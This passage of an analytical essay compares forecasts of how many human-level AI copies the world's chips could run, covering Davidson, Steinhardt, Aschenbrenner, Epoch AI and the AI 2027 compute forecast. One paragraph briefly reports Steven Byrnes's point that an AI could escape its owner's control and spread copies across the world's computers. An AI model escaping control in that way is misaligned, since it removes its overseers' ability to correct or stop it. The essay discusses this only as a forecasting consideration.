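Chips also do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. In training, as in reading a prompt, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once, which avoids the memory delays that slow generation. Davidson's 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was the speed that GPT-4's chips achieved in training, and he assumed they could sustain that speed afterwards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in ordinary training.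 For reinforcement learning, which is largely text generation, they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These ranges are assumptions rather than measurements, and the difference between the two for reinforcement learning suggests that little is publicly known about the real figures.

Someone defending the overhang estimate put the loss at a factor of 3 to 10, partly because AI companies were charging several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The commenter who had raised the memory problem replied that prices reflect an average customer, whose requests are short. If one agent's context fills a tenth of the available memory, only about ten agents can share the chips, but it takes hundreds to keep the chips' arithmetic units busy. Even the defender's smaller correction would cut Davidson's 300,000 copies to between 30,000 and 100,000. By comparison,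 devrandom's 2,000 tokens per second works out at 28% of an H100's peak speed, in the upper part of Denain and Wu's range for training.

### Would the copies stay on the training chips?

All of these estimates count only the chips that trained the model. Steven Byrnes objects that those chips would limit the number of copies only briefly. A company whose AI could do any job that people do remotely would earn more from a rented chip than any other customer could, so it could outbid the others and spend the income on renting more chips until its AI ran on most of the world's computing power. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would end up running human-level AI whichever won. Byrnes adds that a thief could steal the model, or the AI could escape its owner's control, and copies might then spread across the world's computers without anyone paying.

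Defenders of the smaller pool reply that cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts, and that rival AI developers would compete for the rest. A government that built or took control of such an AI might also allow it to run only at a few secure sites.

Later events give some support to both sides. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes OpenAI as renting mostly on long-term contracts, which keep the same chips in its service for several years. A newcomer could not take over those chips in a week at any price. But contracts can also move large blocks of hardware from one developer to another, even between competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The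 deal also covers part of a second site and will cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

The security argument depends on what a government would allow. AI companies do not currently insist on running their models on their own hardware. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and they also host the two companies' models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI, the developer may have no operational control over the chips used for this hosting, in which case it could not switch them to research. If a government allowed the model to run only on hardware its developer owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost nothing to run it on, so a government would more plausibly approve particular cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so both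 a developer looking for more chips and a government trying to stop it would have only a few sellers to deal with.

The two sides also disagree about how long the first human-level AI would remain the best one. Some defenders of the smaller pool imagine that progress stalls soon after it arrives, perhaps because governments order a pause or a war over Taiwan interrupts chip production. The number of copies would then matter for years. Byrnes replies that such events would stop developers from training a better model, or factories from making new chips, but existing chips could still run the existing model. He seems right, although a pause that also covered running models might slow its spread. A long stall gives the owner more time to rent hardware, which makes the training cluster a worse guide to the number of copies.

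### How large each pool is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. By its estimates, Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 615,000. The margins of error are wide, especially for DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's.

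A training run uses only part of a developer's chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

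Serving customers takes another large share. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

These figures give a rough idea of how much of a developer's computing lies outside the training cluster. If OpenAI's 9.6% also held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its computing that year. If all of that went to a single 100-day run, the run would have occupied about 18% of OpenAI's chips, or roughly 305,000 H100-equivalents. The table is based on the assumptions that every copy needs as much computation per token as Davidson assumed for GPT-4 and generates 10 tokens per second, and that the chips reach 10% of their peak speed. Under these assumptions, each H100-equivalent can run ten copies.

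| Pool at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-day training run at OpenAI | 305,000 | 3 million |
| OpenAI's inference chips | 870,000 | 9 million |
| All the chips OpenAI used | 1.74 million | 17 million |
| All the chips the five developers used | 6.1 million | 61 million |
| All the AI chips in operation | 16 million | 160 million |

The last pool is about 50 times as large as the first. The world total is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess how long buyers take to install new chips. If the delay was six months instead of three, about 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Many of those chips were used to choose advertisements, generate images or run smaller companies' models, and an AI developer would have to outbid all of those users to reach the figure in the bottom row.

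The table implies that, on the same assumptions, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 12 million copies of a GPT-4-sized model at 10 tokens per second, or 1.2 million at 100 tokens per second if the higher speed did not reduce the chips' total output. Anthropic therefore had enough hardware for a million fast instances of a model that size two years before the date in Amodei's forecast. His forecast still depends on whether a model of Nobel Prize standard can run on as little computing power per copy.

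A single developer's share of the world's computing power may grow even if nobody builds the AI that Byrnes describes. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the operating total at the end of that year. If two companies with 20% kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's total kept tripling, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

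## How many workers are there if a worker is measured in tokens?

To turn running instances of a language model into people, a forecaster has to decide how many tokens a person's work amounts to. Some forecasters build their whole estimate on that figure. They work out how many tokens a company's chips can generate in a given time and divide by the number that stands for one person's work in the same time:

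**human-equivalents = tokens generated ÷ tokens that match one person's work**

Davidson equated one researcher with a model producing 10 tokens per second, or 600 per minute. Other forecasters have used rates from 100 to 17,000 tokens per minute. For the same total output, a higher rate per worker means fewer workers.

### Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) forecast the abilities of the leading language models of 2030 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He expected the computation used to train such a model to be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. His range of 400,000 to 10 million years covers the 25th to the 75th percentile of his forecast, so he saw an even chance that the true figure would fall outside it.

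Steinhardt estimated the speed of human thought in words per minute. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. For thinking, he relied on a 2016 study by Korba, which found that people think in abbreviated form at about 380 words a minute, equivalent to about 4,200 if the thoughts were written out as full sentences. He chose 380 because it was close to most of the other rates. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute.

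He began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same amount of computation could have generated about 900 billion tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, day and night, would take 3,400 years to produce that many.

For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times as large as GPT-3's. Under Chinchilla scaling, a developer with more computing power enlarges the model and the training text by the same factor, so each grows with the square root of the total computation. The number of tokens the model could generate with as much computation as its training used would then grow about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been for its computing budget, and correcting for that brought the total to 2.5 million years.

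Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of training text. If developers could use only high-quality writing, he thought, the 180-fold increase might shrink to 8-fold. If they had models write new training material, it might reach 300-fold, because generating text and discarding most of it adds to the compute used in training. In his example, a model makes 32 attempts at each problem and the developer trains on five of them, so each training step takes as much compute as generating 8.4 tokens, compared with 3 in ordinary training. He settled on about 100-fold and 1.8 million years. His stated factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range.

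Steinhardt's figure for GPT-4 was 130,000 years, close to what Davidson's calculation implies. Davidson's 300,000 copies would generate 3 × 10¹³ tokens in the four months he assumed for training, which is 114,000 years of thought at 500 tokens a minute. Steinhardt was more cautious than Karnofsky about later models, and expected about 18 million years of work for the 10³⁰ FLOP training run that Karnofsky imagined.

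All of these years assume work around the clock, seven days a week, so 1.8 million of them equal about 7.6 million years of full-time employment at 40 hours a week.

Steinhardt also forecast that each copy would work at five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. At five times human speed, he wrote, 1.8 million copies could finish all the work in 2.4 months. The training chips could do this only if they had also trained the model in 2.4 months, because training and the work take the same amount of computation. Elsewhere in the post he allowed up to 1.2 years for training, which gave him enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips could run only 300,000 copies at five times human speed, and the work would take 1.2 years.

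Some of what he expected for 2030 came early. He had timed GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute in April 2023, almost exactly the rate he assumed for humans. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post reported that a later version of GPT-4 reached about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release that November, before slowing to about 1,200. Enough hardware also exists to perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 1.2 years. That takes about 900,000 H100s if they reach 30% of their peak speed, and OpenAI used about twice that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though for many separate jobs.

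### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that AI could be doing the work of the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. He estimated that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, and that these would soon work at more than 10 times human speed.

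Steinhardt had derived the cost of a token from the size of the model. Aschenbrenner used the price that OpenAI charged its customers:

- GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model for much of the previous year, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens.
- A company in 2027 would have tens of millions of A100-equivalents (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100), each costing about $1 an hour.
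- At the same price per token, those chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour. This implies about 30 million chips.
- A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.

Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives the equivalent of 167 million people, which Aschenbrenner rounded up to 200 million. He then set aside half of the chips for experiments, leaving enough for 100 million. Working day and night, these would supply as many hours as about 420 million employees working 40-hour weeks.

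Aschenbrenner uses a market price, which makes each token look expensive. By his figures, an A100 generates about 9 tokens per second. At its peak speed, the chip could perform 34 trillion operations in the time it takes to generate one token, nearly 100 times as many as GPT-4 needs if outside estimates of its design are right. The price also has to cover idle chips, slow memory, the reading of prompts and OpenAI's profit. A company running its own model would not pay that profit, so its chips might generate more tokens than he assumed.

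Aschenbrenner's figure for human thought has the opposite effect, raising the number of workers. He used 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Steinhardt's rate, calling it a rough guess and inviting readers to consider their own internal monologue. Both men put GPT-4's speed at around 500 tokens a minute, which Steinhardt counted as one person and Aschenbrenner as five. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers could therefore be 20 million instances running at GPT-4's speed, which Steinhardt would have counted as 20 million people.

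The later speed-up to 10 times human speed is a separate forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the automated researchers to make themselves faster first. He pointed to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was about 10 times faster than the original GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release and did about as well on tests of reasoning. But 100 million researchers at 10 times human speed would do the work of a billion people, so the software would have to use less computing for the same work, or the company would need more chips.

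### Would the price per token stay flat?

Aschenbrenner assumed that tokens from the models of 2027 would cost about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, even though the models would be far more capable. One of his two reasons was the recent trend in prices. GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

The other reason was a calculation using "effective compute", the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If extra hardware and better methods each contribute a factor of 100, effective compute rises 10,000-fold. Under Chinchilla scaling, model size grows with the square root of effective compute, so the model becomes 100 times larger and each token takes 100 times as much compute. If the better methods also cut the compute needed to run the model by a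 factor of 100, the compute per token stays the same. Aschenbrenner conceded that savings in training do not always carry over to running a model, but he thought other savings in inference could make up the difference.

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Davidson assumed that each generation of models would cost 10 times as much per token as the last. If the AI researchers of 2027 ran on a model two generations after GPT-4, his assumption would reduce Aschenbrenner's estimate from 100 million to 1 million.

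Aschenbrenner was, if anything, too cautious about price. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens, a third of the price he had used for GPT-4 Turbo, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. His hardware forecast also looks reasonable. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with the arithmetic speed of about 5.6 million A100s. If its computing power quadrupled in 2026, as it had in 2025, OpenAI would start 2027 with the equivalent of about 22 million A100s.

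Aschenbrenner allowed 6,000 tokens for an hour of human work, or 100 a minute, and wrote that this rate already accounted for future models using more tokens. The allowance was too low for GPT-5, a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, about 17 to 170 times what Aschenbrenner had allowed.

His estimate can be redone with these figures. Half of his chips would generate 500 billion tokens an hour at the old price, or 1.5 trillion at GPT-5's. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each human hour, 1.5 trillion tokens would be enough for 1.5 million to 15 million workers. His original figures imply that an hour of AI work would cost 18 cents, whereas GPT-5 used $1 to $10 worth of tokens for each human hour, even though each token was cheaper. The price of AI work can therefore rise even if the price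 per token stays flat or falls.

### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used measurements of this kind in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate for Epoch AI that October. Counting only tasks that AI could already perform, they estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people by running GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They called the calculation speculative.

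To estimate how many tokens OpenAI could generate, Epoch AI first estimated from press reports that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them, or 480,000, running models for users. It assumed that these chips reached 5–30% of their peak speed and used low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-5's size, so Epoch AI guessed that the model had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters and used 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. This put the output between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

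The authors also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and they projected 4 billion by September. They assumed that messages averaged 4,000 tokens each and that developers using GPT-5 through their own programs added a quarter to the total. This gave 20 trillion tokens a day, within the range they had calculated from the hardware. They combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion.

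As a check, Epoch AI compared this with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because "processed" tokens may include input as well as output.

The assumption of 4,000 tokens per message is also weak. That is about 3,000 words, far longer than most chatbot answers, so it makes sense only if it includes a lot of hidden reasoning. If the true average were 1,000 tokens, the usage figure would fall to 5 trillion tokens a day, below the range calculated from the hardware.

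The other half of the calculation is the number of tokens in a person's working day. Epoch AI started with Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not accept this figure as it stood, because it assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token of human thought.

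They therefore made a second calculation using software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would be worth 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 7.5 million. The combined median of 7 million is close to this, and the count based on thinking speed seems mainly to have raised the top of the interval.

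Each of the 7 million workers works eight hours a day, seven days a week. With a five-day week, the same output would equal about 10 million workers. The estimate divides up OpenAI's entire output, so these workers would need the chips that were already serving ChatGPT's users.

The estimate accounts for memory only in its assumption about what percentage of peak speed the chips reach. Epoch AI noted that long contexts would lower that percentage, and that a more careful calculation would add up the speed of OpenAI's memory directly. Agents on long tasks have long contexts, so there could be fewer workers for the tasks people would most want them to do.

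OpenAI's actual output was by then far above Steinhardt's forecast. At his rate of 500 tokens a minute, day and night, its 19 trillion tokens a day equalled the thinking of 26 million people, compared with the 1.5 million copies he expected one organisation to run in 2030. He had assumed a much larger model, which by his figures would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 was between 1/200 and 1/35 of that.

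### Was the estimate corrected?

The published article's summary line says OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of digital workers, but its text says 7 million.

The same article's comparison with the human brain doesn't fit 7 million either. Epoch AI divided OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and got about 100,000 workers, which it described as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But 7 million is only 70 times larger than 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, which would also explain "tens of millions".

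The most likely explanation is that an earlier version gave a higher figure and these two passages weren't updated. This is an inference, because the article carries no correction notice. "Tens of millions" is a reasonable reading of the article's inputs, since weighting 7.5 million and 80 million equally on a logarithmic scale gives about 24 million. But 7 million is the better figure to cite, because it is the one the article explains and gives an interval for.

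The brain comparison does little to confirm either number. It counts every worker as using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around the clock, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. By Epoch AI's own figures, GPT-5 could do an eight-hour day of METR's tasks with less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and perhaps as little as 8 × 10¹⁶.

### How much work does a token do?

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post published on 01.me in March 2026, put the number of AI workers worldwide at 6.8 million, close to Epoch AI's earlier number. It assumed that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second. One of its methods started from the revenue of the large AI providers, about $90 billion a year, and calculated how many workers that money would pay for. This method measured what customers were buying, whereas Epoch AI measured what one company's chips could produce.

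The next table keeps OpenAI's output at 19 trillion tokens a day and changes only the number of tokens that count as one person's eight-hour workday.

| Tokens per day's work | Source of the rate | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | Aschenbrenner | 396 million |
| 240,000 | Steinhardt; Epoch AI, from thinking speed | 79 million |
| 288,000 | Davidson | 66 million |
| 800,000 | Epoch AI, from METR's tasks, low | 24 million |
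| 2.9 million | 01.me | 6.6 million |
| 8 million | Epoch AI, from METR's tasks, high | 2.4 million |

The rates based on human thought depend heavily on what counts as a word of thought. If Steinhardt had used 4,200 words a minute, the rate for fully spelled-out thinking, a working day would come to about 2.7 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 7 million workers. This matches Epoch AI's median only by coincidence, because the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to fix a program doesn't depend on how fast people think.

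Steinhardt recognised the problem in 2023, pointing out that a model's words are often finished writing, such as code or an argument with references, which takes a person much longer per word than thinking does. But models are also wordy, so each of their words may accomplish less. He also suspected that four tokens for every three words was too low. At two tokens per word, which he thought might be more realistic, his estimate of 1.8 million years would fall to 1.2 million.

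The exchange rate between human and AI tokens also changes from task to task. Epoch AI gave translation as a case where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator finishes 3,000 words in a day, which counts as 240,000 tokens of thought by the 380-word measure. A model that translates without reasoning first can write the same text in about 4,000 tokens, so each AI token replaces 60 human ones. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 tokens for each token of human thought. An AI token therefore replaces about 2,000 times as much human thought in translation as it does on the hardest of these tasks.

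If a translator produces 4,000 tokens a day, OpenAI's output would equal the work of almost 5 billion translators. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is useless as a description of a workforce because the world doesn't have that much text to translate. A total such as 7 million averages over some mix of tasks, so a different mix would change it.

With a fixed human rate, the worker count can also rise faster than the amount of work done. If a new model writes twice as much reasoning to reach the same answers, a company that serves it will generate more tokens, so the count will rise although no more work gets done. If a company replaces a large model with one a tenth of its size, the same chips can generate about 10 times as many tokens. The count would then rise about tenfold, even if the smaller model failed at half of the tasks.

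Epoch AI's method based on METR's tasks avoids the first of these errors, because a wordier model produces more tokens in total but also needs more for each task. It also handles the switch to a smaller model better, if someone measures the smaller model on the same tasks and counts the tokens spent on failed attempts.

But METR's tasks all involve software, and Epoch AI had to use them as a proxy for everything else AI could do. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work a less measured variable, and suggests watching whether future systems can keep it between the low millions and the low tens of millions per human workday. At 20 million tokens per workday, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would match the work of fewer than a million people.

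## How many copies must be given up for speed?

OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day could come from many slow copies or fewer fast ones. On real chips, making each copy faster usually reduces total output, slightly at first and then steeply. The estimates so far have mostly assumed that total output stays the same, so that running each copy ten times faster means running a tenth as many.

### Smaller batches on one server

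In one step, a server reads the parameters once and each agent's context once, and every agent in the batch gets its next token:

**time per token = (size of the parameters + number of agents × size of one context) ÷ memory speed**

The invented example in the first section had servers of eight H100s, which together read 26.4 terabytes (TB) per second. The parameters took up 100 GB and each agent's 10,000 tokens of context about 3.3 GB. If nothing but memory slows the server down, the formula gives these speeds:

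| Agents on the server | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 42 | 6,700 |
| 40 | 114 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 199 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 256 | 256 |

Cutting the number of agents from 160 to 40 makes each one 2.7 times as fast and reduces total output by a third. Cutting it from 10 to 1 reduces total output by 87% and makes the remaining agent only 29% faster. With so few agents, nearly all the time needed to generate a token goes to reading the model's parameters, and removing agents doesn't shorten that step.

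The trade-off depends on the size of the contexts. With a cache as small as DeepSeek's, 160 contexts would add less than 2 GB to what the server reads, and all 160 agents could run at about 250 tokens per second. Real systems would be slower, because the formula leaves out the time chips spend waiting for each other.

### Why adding chips stops helping

A company can also speed up a model by dividing it among more chips, so that each chip reads fewer parameters. In 2022 Steinhardt argued that spreading the work over eight times as many chips should make a model four times faster while halving the efficiency of each chip. Erdil asks why, if that is true, companies don't serve their models much faster.

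His answer is communication. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and the chips have to combine their partial results about four times per layer before they can continue. In a simplified version of his model:

**time per token = time spent combining results + size of the parameters ÷ (number of chips × memory speed)**

The second term shrinks as the company adds chips, but the first grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, so beyond some point adding chips makes the model slower. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B on H100s reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second at 26 chips. For GPT-4, he uses an outside estimate of its design and gets a top speed of 56 tokens per second at 173 chips.

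Top speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times larger runs at about half the speed. Google's tests of its PaLM models fit this rule well, with the 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameter models taking at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. A company that kept the old speed could instead use the faster memory to serve far more agents.

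The chips exchange more data as the batch grows, so a company that wants the highest speed has to make its batches very small. If communication only added a fixed delay, running a model at top speed would cost about three times as much per token as running it as cheaply as possible. In Erdil's full model, the difference is much larger. An economical setup for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, serves 247 requests on 54 H100s at 116 tokens per second each. The fastest possible setup serves one request on 14 H100s at 215 tokens per second. At the economical setting, those 14 chips would have served 64 requests, so the owner gives up 63 of 64 copies to make the remaining one less than twice as fast. Speeds between these two extremes would require giving up fewer copies.

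Some speed can be gained while giving up almost no copies. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. Erdil assumed that the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. On that assumption, speculative decoding made Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast at the same cost per token. His figures for DeepSeek-V3 already include speculative decoding.

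### Dean's million copies at 50 times human speed

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) explicitly includes speed in its count of AI copies. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research.

Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The leading company would have 15–20% of the total. It would use only 6% of its share to run AI researchers, because running more would leave too little computing power for their experiments. Dean estimated that this 6% could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second, by the end of 2027.

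Dean based the count on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. Most of the copies would run on a hypothetical chip, the 2027-IC, which he expected AI companies to design with AI's help. It would have as much silicon as 60 H100s, with 17.8 TB of memory stacked on top. It would do arithmetic 100 times as fast as an H100 and read memory 200 times as fast, at 720 TB per second. Ordinary chips with the same arithmetic speed would therefore support about half as much output. The company would devote the equivalent of 4,000 of the new chips to AI researchers in early 2027 and 10,000 at the end of the year.

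The model would have 10 trillion parameters. Dean put the growth in training computation since GPT-4 at 1,000-fold. He multiplied an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o by the square root of that growth, which gives 6.3 trillion, and rounded up. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 5 TB. He allowed each copy 20,000 tokens of context, which takes up 25 GB.

He then worked out two extremes for 1,000 chips:

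- **Many copies.** Each chip holds the whole model and has 11 TB left for contexts, enough for 440 copies. It reads 16 TB per step, so each copy gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.
- **Fast copies.** Ten chips share one model and serve 10 copies. Together they read 5.3 TB per step at 7,200 TB per second, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens per second.

For early 2027 he chose a point in between, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. He did not show his calculation, but his formula gives exactly that result if four chips share each model and serve 300 copies.

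| Setup, per 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per model | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Four chips per model, 300 copies | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| Ten chips per model, 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

The copies in the second row run five times faster than those in the first, which reduces output by only 13%. Those in the third row run six times faster than those in the second, but this reduces output by 92% from the second row's level.

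These speeds assume that chips lose no time communicating. Dean acknowledged that he had not fully modelled such delays, but was relatively confident that they would not change the results much. Erdil's figures suggest that they would on hardware like Nvidia's. Dean's model has 250 layers, so at four exchanges per layer the chips would combine results 1,000 times per token. Nvidia's software takes at least 6.8 microseconds each time, which adds 6.8 milliseconds per token. A speed of 230 tokens per second would fall to about 90, and 1,350 to about 130. If a custom chip cut the delay to 1 microsecond per exchange, 230 would fall only to about 190. Dean's middle setting therefore depends on fast links between chips as well as fast memory.

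### How the forecast relates to the story

The scenario gives different numbers from Dean's quarterly table. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, and in September it runs 300,000 at 50 times. Both documents assume humans think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second, so each pair of figures can be converted into total output.

| Date | Source | Copies | Multiple of human speed | Total tokens per second |
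|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Dean's table | 300,000 | 17 | 69 million |
| March 2027 | Story | 200,000 | 30 | 80 million |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Dean's table | 500,000 | 27 | 180 million |
| September 2027 | Story | 300,000 | 50 | 200 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Dean's table | 600,000 | 32 | 258 million |
| End of 2027 | Dean's summary | 1 million | 50 | 667 million |

The first four rows are consistent, since the story describes fewer, faster copies with roughly the same total output as Dean's table. The last row fits less well, because the million copies in Dean's summary would produce 2.6 times as much as the 600,000 in his table for the same quarter. The table may describe an average for the quarter while the summary describes its last days, but Dean does not explain the difference.

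Whether 10,000 chips could run a million copies at that speed depends on how much smaller the model gets. At 667 million tokens per second, the chips could read only about 11 GB for each token, less than half of the 25 GB that one context took up in the original model. Dean expected the AI researchers to find algorithms good enough for a model with 2 trillion parameters to outperform the earlier one with 10 trillion. A smaller model usually has a smaller cache too, so his figure of a million is possible.

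In Dean's table, total text output rises 3.7-fold during 2027. Having more chips accounts for a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for the smaller model, even though it has a fifth of the parameters. Dean expected most of the improvement to be in quality, with the AI going from about the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human.

The scenario also counts several copies as one worker. It equates the 200,000 copies of March 2027 with 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, which implies four copies per coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, say in a footnote that each of these automated coders uses the equivalent of about eight copies, which would mean 25,000 coders.

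### What has changed since April 2025

Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million that January, and Epoch AI's later figure was 16 million. Dean also assumed that the leading company would average 1 million during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million over the year, which averages about 1 million.

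The leading companies also seem to be keeping up with his forecast for 2026 and 2027. Dean assumed an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that imply another fourfold increase for OpenAI and Anthropic that year, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million by December. For 2027, Dean expected about 10 gigawatts, and OpenAI is planning internally for a "low double-digit" number. Dean also forecast that the leading company would spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

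The memory forecast is harder to check because it assumes a custom chip for 2027. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, reads its memory at about 22 TB per second, slightly faster than Dean expected of Nvidia's 2027 chip. Matching the memory speed of one 2027-IC would take 33 Rubins, which would have to exchange data over longer links.

Dean's assumptions now look too low for context length and too high for memory per token. He assumed 20,000 tokens of context, but agents work with far more. At the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI's index assumes, only 33 copies would fit on a 2027-IC instead of 440. But he also allowed 1.25 megabytes of memory per token, while the main part of DeepSeek's cache needs only 890 bytes, though for a much smaller model. If a very large model needed anywhere near that little memory per token, long contexts would no longer limit the number of copies.

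The authors have mostly revised when AI would be good enough to do the work. In July 2025 they noted in the scenario that updates to their model had pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by 1.5 years. In a note from that December, they added that Lifland's own median had been 2030 when the scenario came out. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moves the dates slightly earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the same group, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to stop it.

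They also now expect hardware growth to slow later in the decade, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on their unpublished work for a scenario about Europe. It estimates that the world's AI computing power is growing about 2.2-fold a year now, and that this will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031 as chipmakers run short of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A later arrival date would still tend to raise the number of copies, because even if growth averaged only 1.5-fold a year, the amount of hardware would more than triple during a three-year delay.

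### What speed is worth

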